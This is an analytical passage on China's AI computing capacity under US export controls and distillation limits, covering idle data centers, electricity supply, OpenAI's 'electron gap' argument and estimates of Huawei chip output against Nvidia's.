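Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, is among those most exposed to losing overseas computing because it rents what it uses for training and prefers overseas providers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If it lost all overseas access, it would expect 12 months or more between releases instead of six, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person thought Kimi K4 could slip to about mid-2027 and said computing available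 in China could not make up for the loss.

That estimate comes from one unnamed person and assumes a complete cutoff. American companies have also slowed Moonshot by making it harder to train other models on the outputs of theirs, a technique called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the limits on distillation would matter sooner, in updates to existing models, while the computing rule would have more effect on the large training runs for new flagship models.

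Moonshot is trying to rent more computing in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule applies worldwide, so a large contract in Europe would still need a license. In the model, Chinese companies would lose about 396 EFLOPS if they lost a quarter of all available AI capacity, assuming they used that quarter as efficiently as their capacity at home. Raising domestic utilization from 45% to 60% would add the same amount, but small, scattered centers cannot replace the large clusters that Moonshot needs.

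The rule has also left capacity unused outside China. Bloomberg found a surplus in Asia after the change, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Whether overbuilding proves that state planning wastes capital

The Strategist treats China's idle centers as evidence of wasteful state-led investment. Its publisher, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, receives Australian government funding and focuses on security threats, including those from China. RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, finds some Chinese policy wasteful but expects state support to help Chinese AI companies overall.

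The idle local centers probably cost less than critics suggest. China had about 200 finished AI centers in early 2025. If they averaged 1,000 to 5,000 accelerators each, at the 300,000 yuan per chip of the planned H200 project in Inner Mongolia, they would have cost 60–300 billion yuan, or $9–44 billion. Even if every center were useless, the loss would be 1–6% of what the four American companies are spending in 2026, but 9–44% of the more than $100 billion in state funding that Reuters reported.

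The unused chips may be a greater loss than the money. Beijing can borrow more yuan, but it cannot quickly replace accelerators that a county has left in boxes and Tencent would have used. The criticism is strong against local governments that bought scarce chips without customers, but weaker against the national program as a whole, because private companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba use much of China's capacity.

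### Whether empty buildings give China a head start

A more favorable view is that overbuilding prepares China for when more chips become available. In Fortune (2025), Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, describes a tour of AI hubs where people considered energy a "solved problem". Ma's company depends on foreign interest in Chinese technology. Local officials and data center owners have a more direct stake in this argument, because it lets them present empty halls as reserve capacity.

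The reserve is large compared with the supply of chips. If a third of China's 24 gigawatts is empty, filling those 8 gigawatts with Huawei systems would take about 4 million chips, or almost three years of production at the 2026 rate. Many of the halls would also need liquid cooling and heavier power equipment first. Building more halls now does little for computing, because China can build them quickly when they are needed. Substations take much longer to build, so an idle site with a strong grid connection may be worth keeping.

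The benefit would come sooner if Washington and Beijing both allowed large sales of Nvidia chips. One million H200s would fill about 1.7 gigawatts of data center capacity and raise China's usable computing in the model by 36%, and China could probably power them quickly. DeepSeek's plans show how domestic chips could also fill sites in western China. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and they would go into a new building rather than an idle one.

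### OpenAI's "electron gap"

OpenAI argues that China's faster growth in power supply, which it calls the "electron gap", threatens the American lead in AI. Lehane asked the White House to set a target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year, about twice what the United States added in 2024, and also sought faster permits and grid connections. OpenAI would benefit directly because it had already announced almost 7 gigawatts of data centers under its Stargate program. In *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), OpenAI also asks for federal energy loans and for loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips.

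Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds large data centers, has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity supply.

Electricity alone cannot give China the lead in usable computing. Most of its new power goes to other uses, so the gap in generation is a poor measure of AI capacity. If China built all 50 gigawatts of its scheduled and announced projects and kept a quarter of its capacity full of accelerators, it would have about 3,660 EFLOPS of usable computing, less than half the American total even if the United States added nothing. China would also need about 6 million more Huawei chips, which is four years of production at the 2026 rate.

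OpenAI's argument is stronger as a warning about how fast the United States can keep growing. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research center CSIS, calls electricity the tightest limit on American computing. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues instead that the country has enough electricity but struggles to get it to where developers need it. If so, a national target for new power plants would address only part of the problem. Yew and Wen cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

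Pressure on the American power supply should increase soon. SemiAnalysis expects 62 gigawatts of new American data centers in 2028, more than all the generating capacity the country added in 2024. Some of those sites will have their own gas plants, and many will open late. But if the power supply grows no faster than it did in 2024, some of the chips American companies buy could sit unused until there is electricity to run them.

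OpenAI also quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting that the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy". On ChinaTalk's figures this is a long way off, because everything else at the American site would have to become about 94% cheaper for electricity to make up half the three-year cost.

### Whether chips decide the matter

ChinaTalk estimates that electricity is only about 5% of a large site's three-year cost, while using Huawei's hardware roughly halves the computing a site can do. On this view, chips matter far more than cheap power. ChinaTalk is funded partly by paid subscriptions and has no obvious stake in chip or power suppliers.

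CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, cites the chip gap to argue for keeping export controls. It estimates that Huawei's computing output in 2026 would be 4% of Nvidia's even if Huawei made 2 million chips, half a million more than Epoch AI expects. Although CFR is advocating a policy, its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

Electricity still matters despite its small share of the cost. A data center cannot open without a transformer, for example, even though the transformer is a tiny part of its budget. American companies would gladly pay more for power if that brought it sooner, and ChinaTalk warns that some places may run out. The 5% figure shows that cheap electricity gives China little cost advantage, but it does not measure how long an American developer waits for a connection.

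Comparing chips by raw speed may also exaggerate Huawei's disadvantage, because some inference depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory. By that measure, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output, using only Chinese HBM, to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028, while its output measured by raw speed stays near 1% of Nvidia's. Huawei is also linking more chips into each system, and its lower performance per watt matters less where electricity is plentiful.

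Huawei's software is a disadvantage for now. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm that advises companies on China, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen at first, although the switch to Chinese chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.
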